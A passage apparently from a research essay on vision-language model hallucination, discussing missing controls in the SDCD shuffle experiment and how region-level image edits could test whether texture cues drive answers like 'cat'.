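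*SDCD* didn't run this control. It compared the shuffle with Gaussian noise but didn't match the size of the corrections or sort the errors by cause. *Beyond Blind Noising* says that noise removes useful visual information as well as provoking hallucinations, so it isn't a neutral baseline. Qiu and colleagues report extra comparisons for mixed damage, missing regions and compression, but these don't separate the edge view from the jigsaw view or include sham corrections.

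Newer methods could make the control more precise. *Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) describes a move from altering the whole picture to altering selected regions or image tokens. A researcher could replace the cushion's fur with plain cloth, leave its outline and the rest of the sofa unchanged, and check whether the model becomes less likely to answer "cat".
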